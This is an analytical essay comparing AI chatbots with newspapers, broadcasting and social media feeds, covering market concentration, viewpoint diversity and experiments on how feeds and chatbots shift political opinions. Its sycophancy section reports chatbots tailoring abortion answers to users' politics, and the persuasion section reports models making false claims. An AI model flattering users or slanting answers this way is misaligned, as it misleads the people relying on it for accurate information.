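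Some of the money paid for professional staff and news by telegraph, and some for faster presses. A handpress printed about 250 sheets an hour, early steam presses 500 to 1,000, and the rotary press of 1846 about 12,000. The machines made it more expensive to start a newspaper but much cheaper to print each copy, and the new mass-circulation papers sold for a penny. Similarly, training a frontier AI model is expensive, but each use of the trained model costs far less.

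Benkler is mainly concerned with how the higher cost changed people's reasons for publishing. Many people could find $500, and might spend it on a political cause, a religious quarrel or a hobby. Anybody who spent $100,000 needed a business that would earn it back, which usually meant selling advertisements to a mass readership. That need could change a newspaper's content without its owner ordering a change of opinion. The *Herald* and its competitor the *Sun* moved away from politics and business towards crime, human-interest stories and invented sensations.

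American newspapers became less partisan as the cost of publishing rose. About 85% of them had a party affiliation in 1850, according to Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who also found a large drop in partisan and charged language across the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The timing doesn't prove that rising costs caused the drop, but a publisher with expensive presses to pay for has a good reason not to offend readers of either party.

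AI developers that need hundreds of millions of users have the same reason to avoid taking sides. That need is a weaker protection against bias when the owner has money from elsewhere. SpaceX was investing far more in AI than its AI business earned, so it could keep Grok running without attracting users on every side.

The cost of presses also only partly explains why so many cities ended up with one newspaper. Cato Unbound's *The Transaction Costs of Creating a Public* (2009) gives another reason, that buyers and sellers needed a single marketplace to find each other. Somebody selling a bicycle wanted to advertise in the paper most buyers read, and buyers wanted the paper with the most advertisements. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because a person asking about a rash gains little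 directly from a neighbour's use of the same model.

The same essay describes newsprint as a tax on growth, since a newspaper with twice as many readers needs twice as much paper. Electronic media avoided this because almost all of their costs were fixed, and an extra viewer cost a broadcaster practically nothing. A chatbot is more like a newspaper than a television channel in this respect, because each answer uses some compute.

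### Three networks and a crowded spectrum

American television in the 1960s is probably the strongest precedent for the argument that a few producers can dominate what a country learns. Vox reports that roughly 90% of viewers were watching a newscast from ABC, NBC or CBS on a typical evening. If the networks had divided that audience equally, each would have had 30% of viewers. Even if every viewer had also read a newspaper and given it half of their attention, each network would have had about 15% of viewers' attention to news. The earlier estimate for ChatGPT was about 2% of people's attention to news.

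The three networks competed, but they all wanted the broadest possible audience and relied heavily on politicians, military officers and credentialed experts. As a result, their news was similar, and viewers who switched channels would often have heard the same officials. Vox credits this system with wide agreement on basic facts and trust in institutions, but also blames it for helping the government wage a war on false grounds. Chatbot users could face a similar problem if competing models draw on the same material, even without any owner planning it.

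Television was expensive to produce, and the broadcast spectrum had room for only so many channels. Both limits kept the number of networks down, but money could overcome only the first. When cable created more channels in the last decades of the twentieth century, Fox News and MSNBC could enter the market, even though national news was still expensive to produce. The combined audience of the three networks' evening newscasts fell from 52.1 million in 1980 to about 18.8 million in 2026, according to Robinson's *The real ratings shocker*. Much of the decline came before most people used the internet, since Columbia Journalism Review dates its start to 1980. Scarce spectrum had evidently protected the networks from competitors that could have afforded to broadcast.

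Radio was open to many kinds of broadcasters at first. In November 1921 the US Department of Commerce issued the first five broadcasting licences, and another 453 followed within eight months. Many went to universities, churches, unions and local shops. According to Benkler, 74 colleges and universities were running stations by the end of 1922, and thousands of amateurs could afford a simple transmitter.

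The department, under Herbert Hoover, then reserved a new frequency for powerful stations that didn't play records, so a station that wanted to use it had to buy an expensive transmitter and pay for live performers. Benkler argues that this and later decisions systematically favoured large commercial broadcasters over small, educational and religious ones. In 1925 the department stopped issuing licences, so a newcomer had to buy a licence from an existing station.

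In this case the government made entry expensive. Its rules addressed real interference between stations, but they favoured those who could pay for more power. AI regulation could have a similar effect. If a government requires tests costing tens of millions of dollars before companies can release frontier models, the tests may prevent serious harm but also shut out developers that could have paid for the training. Critics of the resulting market might then blame chip prices for a barrier to entry that the law partly created.

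### What loosened the owners' hold

Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel laws tempered the effects of print, and that people had to work hard to create and maintain such institutions. Other remedies dealt more directly with owners who had few competitors.

One was the common-carrier duty, which requires a railway or telephone company to serve everyone on the same terms. The company keeps its expensive network but can't use it to favour some customers over others. For AI, a similar duty could stop operators from refusing lawful customers, which Stanley worries about. It could also require Google to sell competing chatbots access to its search index on the terms that Gemini gets. Opening up a shared source of news has a precedent. Until an antitrust case in the mid-twentieth century, members of the Associated Press, the American news agency, often shut competing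 newspapers out of it.

The duty would have little effect on the content of a model's answers, because a model generates every word of an answer, while a telephone company only carries words its customers choose. A rule requiring equal treatment of all opinions would require someone to decide which opinions count and how much space each deserves, and that person would have much of the power the rule was meant to limit.

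Ownership limits stop one person or company from buying too many outlets. British regulators used this approach when they objected to Fox owning Sky News at a combined share of about 10% of attention to news. No chatbot company has reached that threshold yet. Splitting one up wouldn't guarantee different answers if the new companies trained similar models on similar data. A limit on cross-ownership might do more, since Google runs the dominant search engine, writes the summaries above its results and owns the second most popular chatbot.

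Public broadcasting has the most developed AI counterpart. Britain funded the BBC through a compulsory levy but left editorial decisions to its managers and journalists. Benkler considers it perhaps the gold standard of broadcast journalism, though largely an elite institution for much of the twentieth century. Canada and Australia funded public broadcasters without giving them a monopoly, so commercial stations grew up alongside them. Peter's proposal resembles the Canadian and Australian systems, because governments and civic groups would adapt their own models and run them alongside commercial ones. They could adapt LeCun's shared base model.

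Peter admits that retraining has limits and that reaching a large audience takes costly infrastructure. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference in 2025 for around a billion users, or $8 each. At that rate, a public assistant with 20 million users would cost roughly $160 million a year to run. A small operator would probably pay more for its compute, but many governments could afford that.

Political independence may be harder to secure. Benkler argues that a government should take part in public debate without controlling the platform where it happens. A ministry that ran a chatbot for voters could slant its answers as easily as a company could, and would have an obvious motive to do so just before an election. The BBC's model solves this problem only if its managers stay independent when the government dislikes the coverage.

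Cheaper technology did more than any of these rules to end the networks' dominance of American television news. The closest counterpart in AI is the open-weight model, which can give a new operator most of a leading developer's capability within months and without the cost of training. Cable took decades to have a comparable effect. But a cable channel could produce its own programmes, while most operators of open-weight models still depend on a few developers to publish new models.

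More choice also did harm that some people now want AI to undo. Vox describes the wider range of views that cable and the internet brought as a benefit, but holds cable and the internet partly responsible for weaker intellectual standards and less agreement on facts. Demsas hopes that a few widely used models will restore some of that agreement. A policy that gave every group its own assistant would please LeCun but could work against the agreement Demsas hopes for.

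## Comparison with algorithmic feeds on social media

Social media is a closer comparison to chatbots than television is, because feeds and chatbots both show each person something different and their owners can change them at any time. Arc Digital's *The Third Algorithm* treats search engines, feeds and language models as three successive kinds of software that changed how people get information. The main difference is that a chatbot generates the text its reader sees, while a feed selects posts that other people wrote.

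### One question, two routes

Demsas's essay in The Argument mentions a user on X who asked Grok whether heating and cooling companies really mark up refrigerant by 1,000% to 2,000%. On an ordinary feed, a claim like this starts with a person. A technician posts it, perhaps with a photo of an invoice, and other people reply to agree or object. The platform's software then decides who sees which posts. In simplified form, it predicts how likely a user is to react to each post and gives each kind of reaction a weight:

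score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply)

Suppose a calm explanatory post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while an angry post has a 2% chance of each. If the feed counts likes and replies equally, the calm post ranks higher, with 5.5 points to 4. If the company makes a reply worth ten likes, the angry post ranks higher, with 22 points to 10, and the company has changed what people read without adding, editing or removing any posts.

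A chatbot answers the question with a single text instead of a series of posts. The model writes this text from what it learned in training and any pages it looked up. It may have drawn on both the technician's claim and the objections, but the reader sees only the answer the model wrote after weighing them. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to market prices, which compress what many buyers and sellers know into one number. A buyer can't tell from a price who knew what, and someone reading a chatbot's answer lacks much of the same information.

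A feed's owner can only promote or bury what somebody has written. So many people post that the owner can usually find a post expressing an opinion they want to promote, but they have less control over its wording. A chatbot's operator can influence the emphasis and tone of every sentence the chatbot produces, including sentences that nobody has written.

Disagreement is also easier to see on a feed. A reply that contradicts a post appears below it, although the ranking may push it far down. A chatbot's answer contains an objection only if the model includes one. A post also carries an account name, which may be false, and readers can look through the account's history. A chatbot may provide links, but most users don't open them, and a link doesn't show why the answer includes one fact rather than another.

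Neither social media feeds nor chatbots let readers see what the software left out. Researchers can compare a feed with a baseline, the same posts in chronological order. Milli and colleagues used this baseline in a 2024 audit of Twitter's ranking, which Noah Smith, an economics blogger, describes in an essay republished by Asia Times. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said those posts made them feel worse about that side. Chatbots have no equivalent baseline, because even a base model without later training reflects somebody's choice of data. But an auditor can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times from a fresh account, whereas a feed depends on an account's history, which takes time to imitate.

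Chatbots and social media feeds increasingly overlap. On X, people ask chatbots to fact-check posts in the public replies. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), preliminary work linked the launch of these bots to lower use of Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. If the bots caused that decline, a few companies' models took over work that many users had shared. However, an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), found that its answers often reached only small audiences.

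*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes platforms where language models improve users' posts before publication and add context to what people share. A feed can therefore show posts from a hundred different people that the same model has edited.

### Network effects and cost

Feeds became concentrated mainly through network effects. The software for a basic social network is fairly cheap to write, but the network is useless without users. Ten people on one network form 45 pairs who can reach each other. If five of them move to another, only 20 pairs can still reach each other, so everybody has a reason to stay together. The effect is weaker in practice because most people care only about a small circle, but a newcomer still has to persuade whole groups to move.

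Chatbots have little of this effect, and the number of frontier developers is low mainly because research and training cost so much.

Meta's use of computing power complicates this contrast. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta split its AI compute about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. These systems are also large models with the same basic architecture as chatbots. Half of the capacity Meta owned at the end of 2025 would be roughly equal to all the capacity Anthropic had, although Meta had probably shifted capacity towards frontier AI by then.

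Running a feed to Meta's standard is therefore very expensive. But Facebook had over a billion users years before it had this much compute, and much of the work grows with the number of users and posts. A frontier developer, by contrast, has to pay for training before anyone can use its model. TikTok's success made the two industries more alike. It showed people videos from strangers, so new users didn't need friends on the app, and good recommendations mattered more than on older networks. A company that wants to compete with TikTok or Meta now needs a lot of chips as well as an audience.

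### Leaving a feed and leaving a chatbot

People who leave a social network usually lose their followers and groups, and can get them back only if the other people move too. Even so, a 2025 study by Törnberg, quoted by Smith, found that overall social media use in America had declined, with Facebook, YouTube and X losing ground. Casual users were leaving while the most partisan ones kept posting, so the remaining discussion became more extreme. ChatGPT differs from social media in this respect, because a user who leaves doesn't make the answers worse for anyone else.

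Switching chatbots can be as easy as opening another website, but memory may make it harder. Many chatbots now keep notes about a user or search earlier conversations. Someone who has discussed a chronic illness with one chatbot for a year would have to explain it again to another. This lock-in affects each user separately. A new user has no saved history to lose by choosing a small company, and a long-standing user can leave without persuading friends to come along.

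How easily people can switch chatbots depends largely on what they can take with them. A user can ask the old chatbot to list what it remembers and paste the list into a new one. It's harder to transfer what the company has inferred from the user's behaviour, or the chatbot's connections to their email, calendar and files.

The traffic data don't show how strong this lock-in is. ChatGPT's falling share of visits suggests that people were free to go elsewhere, but its competitors grew mostly without taking visits from it. Memory may have kept its existing users, or people may have added a second chatbot. Data on individual users with long histories would help separate these explanations.

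### The claim that chatbots bring people together

Demsas is one of several writers who think chatbots could reverse the divisions they associate with social media. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes "converging" media, which bring people's views of reality closer together, from "diverging" media, which push them apart. He classes network television as converging and the printing press and social media as diverging, and he expects language models to be converging.

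Matthews's main example is a dispute on X about Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot dead in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which many conservatives in the discussion didn't want to hear. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He argues that a feed chooses different posts for each person, but a chatbot behaves much the same for everybody until they give it context.

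Demsas gives several reasons for expecting this. The leading developers use overlapping training data and hire from the same few thousand researchers, who carry their methods from one company to the next. Developers also train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. She thinks even the models' mistakes tend towards the mainstream.

In passages that Smith quotes, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that people might listen to a model because it can respond to each person's particular doubts, about vaccines for example, without getting tired or frustrated. It is also polite, whereas human experts can seem condescending. Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American writer Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, which would gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials.

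Vox adds that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information. A law firm has little reason to keep paying for a model that invents cases, while a feed can make money from a false post that keeps people scrolling. But this incentive is strongest where customers can check the answer, and weakest on some of the most divisive questions. A programmer soon finds out whether code works. Someone who asks whether immigration lowers wages may never find out, and may prefer the company whose chatbot agrees with them.

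Smith expects convergence for another reason. Democrats and Republicans mostly discuss politics within their own party, but a model learns from both, so its opinions should be nearer to the national average than those of a person's friends. Smith's argument therefore implies that chatbots draw people towards the views of the typical citizen, whereas Williams predicts a pull towards those of the typical specialist, which often differ.

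Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, asked models about a World Values Survey statement that people who dress, act or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. The models often declined to answer, but when they answered, they typically agreed strongly, whereas only 12% of people in the survey did. This result counts against the idea that models express a simple average of opinions worldwide. The training data and later training evidently gave some people's opinions much more weight than others'.

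### How alike rival models' answers are

Piper ran a small but direct test of whether competing chatbots give the same answers. She wrote 15 questions based on the survey, some phrased as requests for personal advice, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language, including English.

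Most answers were very similar. In every language, the models rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, all of them told her it wasn't her fault and recommended organisations that could help. One exception was a political question from a user who wanted to attend a protest against labour laws. DeepSeek helped the user, but when the question was in Chinese it also tried to talk them out of going, which ChatGPT didn't do.

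Part of the similarity across languages may arise because models reason in English and then translate their answers. Piper noticed Claude doing this, and other models may do the same. The similarity between companies' models needs another explanation, such as shared data. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) also found similarities between companies, with Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all giving high priority to values such as benevolence and concern for all people on a 40-item questionnaire.

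*Artificial Hivemind* tested models on open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a product description. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. Answers from different companies' models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases.

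Two answers to the same question naturally share a subject and vocabulary, which raises their scores above the 0.1 to 0.2 that unrelated answers get. To measure this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues scored pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In the original data, answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some similarity therefore remains beyond what the shared request explains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

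Similar slogans say little about whether chatbots agree on facts. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* is more relevant. Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform, gave five models with web search 1,000 claims from its users and asked them to choose one of five verdicts, from "True" to "False". On the 997 claims with usable results:

| Largest difference between any two verdicts | Claims | Share |
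|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as "True" and "Mostly True" | 400 | 40% |
| Two or three steps | 198 | 20% |
| "True" against "False" | 34 | 3% |

Lenz emphasises that the models failed to agree on 63% of claims, but most of those disagreements were by only one step. Claude and Grok chose the same verdict 74% of the time, whereas random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched only about 36% of the time. Grok agreed with Claude more often than GPT-5.6 did, so Musk's ownership didn't make it an outlier on these claims.

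People also tend to send a fact-checker claims they are unsure about, so models probably agree more often on everyday questions. They seem to agree less on raw social media posts. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, while on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. Those posts were often ambiguous, and the bots used models from 2025. Models also make mistakes about breaking news. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was investigating and found multiple errors, including footage that models wrongly placed in Iran or Israel.

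Rival chatbots therefore give people broadly the same facts, though their answers differ on a minority of difficult claims. This supports the convergence thesis more than the idea that AI produces a single opinion.

### Why more companies may not bring more viewpoints

If a country goes from three chatbot companies to ten, its people may still hear much the same things. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used a measure from ecology that makes this easier to see. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, used software to break the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, diversity is

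D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Five equally common claims have a diversity of 5. If one claim makes up 80% of the total and four others make up 5% each, the diversity is about 2.2. Adding seven companies whose models produce the same mixture would leave it at 2.2.

Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of models' claims had increased considerably over three years. But every model they tested still produced a narrower range of claims than the first 40 pages of a Google search, even though their method understated the range in the search results. Letting models search the web increased diversity, though more for some countries than others. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, so spending more on a bigger model may narrow the range of what it tells people. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, similarly found that frontier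 models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

Competition can itself encourage this, because companies that want a mass audience tend to avoid unusual positions, as the three American television networks did. Models trained on a leading model's answers may also pick up its habits.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check when both chatbots learned from the same sources. Three chatbots that each get 10% of questions wrong would all be wrong on 0.1% of questions if their errors were independent, but could all be wrong on 10% if they had learned the same mistakes.

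Models trained on shared data can still differ. The investor Tunguz describes a values test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 scored almost the same, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model were at opposite ends of the scale from secular to traditional. He attributes the similarity to shared data and the differences to choices in later training. An owner who wants a distinctive product can also change its sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite a larger share of low-quality sources than Wikipedia's did. A market with many developers could therefore become more varied if some of them could cover their costs with small audiences. High fixed costs make that difficult for companies that train their own models.

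### When users get different answers

As Demsas concedes, a single model can generate arguments for any side on request, so a socialist and a libertarian can both use ChatGPT to write their pamphlets. She compares this to printing presses, which produced conflicting books while a few institutions decided what to print. The comparison is weaker if a chatbot's operator lets users argue whatever they like.

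Her thesis is more convincing for people who just want to know something. Matthews cites an OpenAI study that found about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information or advice. Somebody who doesn't know that a dispute exists is unlikely to ask for the other side. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with metaphors. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so the models could generate other ideas but offered them less often by default.

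A harder problem for the thesis is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Suppose two people disagree, and each moves a fraction w of the way towards what their chatbot tells them. Then

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × gap between the two answers

The two people's opinions move closer together if the answers they get are closer together than their opinions were. If both get the same answer, the gap shrinks by the fraction w. If each chatbot repeats its user's opinion, the gap stays the same, and if it exaggerates that opinion, the gap grows.

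In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose two such users start at 9.5 and 1, and w is 20%. Identical answers would reduce the gap between them from 8.5 to 6.8, while the answers GPT-5.5 actually gave would reduce it to about 7.5. In this example, adapting to the user removes over 40% of the convergence but doesn't reverse it.

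The 20% comes from the best-known test of the thesis, John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). He had language models play users, some with opinions taken from survey data, and discuss politics with popular chatbots. All the chatbots moved the simulated users away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

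James Rosen-Birch objects in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch assumed how far users would move instead of measuring it. Burn-Murdoch averaged each user's starting position with the chatbot's answer, giving the answer a weight of 20%. Rosen-Birch adds that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for this figure tested models that were instructed to persuade people. In the equation above, a fixed weight of 20% shrinks every gap between users by 20% when they all get the same answer, even if that answer is extreme. The simulation is therefore better evidence of where the chatbots' answers lie than of how they affect public opinion.

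Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest doubt about his own theory. He suspects serious cases are limited to a minority of users who have given a model a great deal of context. But chatbot memory can supply that context for every regular user. It also makes answers harder to compare, since two friends who ask the same question may get answers based on different information.

People may also divide themselves by choosing different chatbots. On X, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. So far this hasn't led to each party getting different facts, since both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

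### Whether the shared answer is right

Even if chatbots lead people to agree, people may agree on something false. In a footnote, Smith distinguishes between getting everybody to believe the same thing and getting them to believe the correct thing. Matthews gives the television example of CBS, whose head fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses. A few years later, a journalist could say the same things on air without trouble.

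The consensus changed partly because people outside it kept arguing. A model that learns to avoid fringe positions could make such arguments harder to find while they are still unpopular. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) makes this complaint from the left, objecting that centrists often dismiss criticism by labelling it a conspiracy theory. Banjo (2026), in *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, worries more about stale ideas. A well-read friend sent her a list of business books from Claude that began with Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, a 2005 celebration of globalisation.

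Sometimes there is no expert consensus to pass on. In the later figures that *Fact-check?* cites, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often, 57.9% of the time. But a person who asks Grok gets one verdict, without the disagreement they could see by asking three fact-checkers. Models also don't reliably signal doubt. In Lenz's test, they rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers.

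### Whether feeds drove people apart

The thesis that chatbots will reverse the effects of social media assumes that social media divided people. From Arse to Elbow points out that Democrats and Republicans began to move apart in the 1970s, long before social media existed. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (October 2025), Williams argues that critics exaggerate how easily algorithms manipulate the public and underestimate how much people want sensational and partisan content. He thinks social media mattered mainly because it let people publish without the approval of editors and other gatekeepers.

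Smith puts more blame on the platforms, and the Twitter audit supports his view of what their software promotes. But seeing angrier posts doesn't necessarily make people angrier, since those who read and post the most may have been angry already.

If Williams is right that demand matters more than algorithms, accurate chatbots will have a limited effect on people who enjoy partisan content. They can keep reading it in their feeds and use ChatGPT for tasks unrelated to politics, such as finding recipes.

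## How far feeds and chatbots change opinions

The power to alter a feed or a chatbot matters only if the altered content changes what people know or think. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose who gets the altered version.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, reports results for more than 20,000 users of each platform over three months. Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party didn't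 measurably change.

Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, and found no change in attitudes either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concluded that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. But these experiments tested what happens when people who have used a ranked feed for years stop using it, so they couldn't show what effect the feed had already had on them.

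### Switching the algorithm on

A later experiment on X tested switching feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept their opinions, just as Meta's users had. People who switched to the ranked feed gave more conservative answers on policy and current events. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the public to about the 55th percentile. These users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.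 Neither group changed its party loyalty or its feelings about the other party.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who were new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. People who later switch back to a chronological feed still see posts from the accounts they began following, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect. This may be why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect.

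The evidence for the shift comes from a fairly small part of the sample, the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. They had actively chosen it, so they may react differently from other users. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Nobody has shown that X designed its ranking to make people more conservative. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

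Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed the ranking of posts in X feeds without X's help. Their study appeared in Science in 2025. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users, who installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence. After a three-day baseline, the extension spent a week moving posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others.

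Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compared this to how much Americans' feelings about the other party had cooled over about three years. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, and the experiment was too short to show whether the change in warmth lasted.

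About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the extension had no measurable effect on how long they spent there. So a platform's owner could probably make a similar change without many complaints.

Researchers have measured what feeds show people more often than how feeds change people's opinions. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used fake accounts to collect over 280,000 recommendations and found that TikTok treated Republican and Democratic accounts differently. Because the accounts were fake, the audit couldn't measure whether this difference changed anyone's opinions.

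### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In most chatbot experiments, researchers tell a model to argue for one side, pay people to talk to it, and ask for their opinion before and after.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the average persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original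 effect remained.

Opinions about candidates moved less. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature). The conversations shifted support by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of this remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the chatbot that favoured her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, which few people had strong views on, the effect reached double digits.

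Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. But the people in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and they had agreed to listen. Voters can ignore an advertisement or close a chatbot that starts to lecture them.

Later experiments suggest that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as how they answer surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models were more persuasive than ordinary people and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the same research, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, according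 to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders.

How much conversation itself adds is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither a message the model tailored to the reader nor a discussion with it was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

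### Facts, errors and the size of the model

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and the most persuasive was telling the model to provide facts and evidence. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

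Conversations with more factual claims also contained more errors. A typical conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one error. In the most persuasive conditions, conversations contained 22.1 claims, of which about 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven errors. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across several countries and models.

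The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". This makes a biased chatbot harder to catch, because an operator could persuade people with accurate facts chosen from one side, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

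Chatbots can also persuade people out of mistaken beliefs. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* notes that conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories and worries about the HPV vaccine. As in the political trials, the researchers chose which way the chatbots argued. The results support the hope that chatbots could bring people closer to the facts, if their operators want that.

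An expensive model has little advantage in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute moves people's opinions about 1.6 points further. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also tested a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which moved opinions about 6 points. When they added a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, the pair moved opinions about 9 points, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o.

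A campaign group with a modest budget could therefore run a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's. The group would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot, while the leading company already has hundreds of millions of users.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

An assistant can influence people who have not agreed to a debate. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

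In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's, and most didn't realise it was biased. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it appeared even in people who rejected the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias made little difference.

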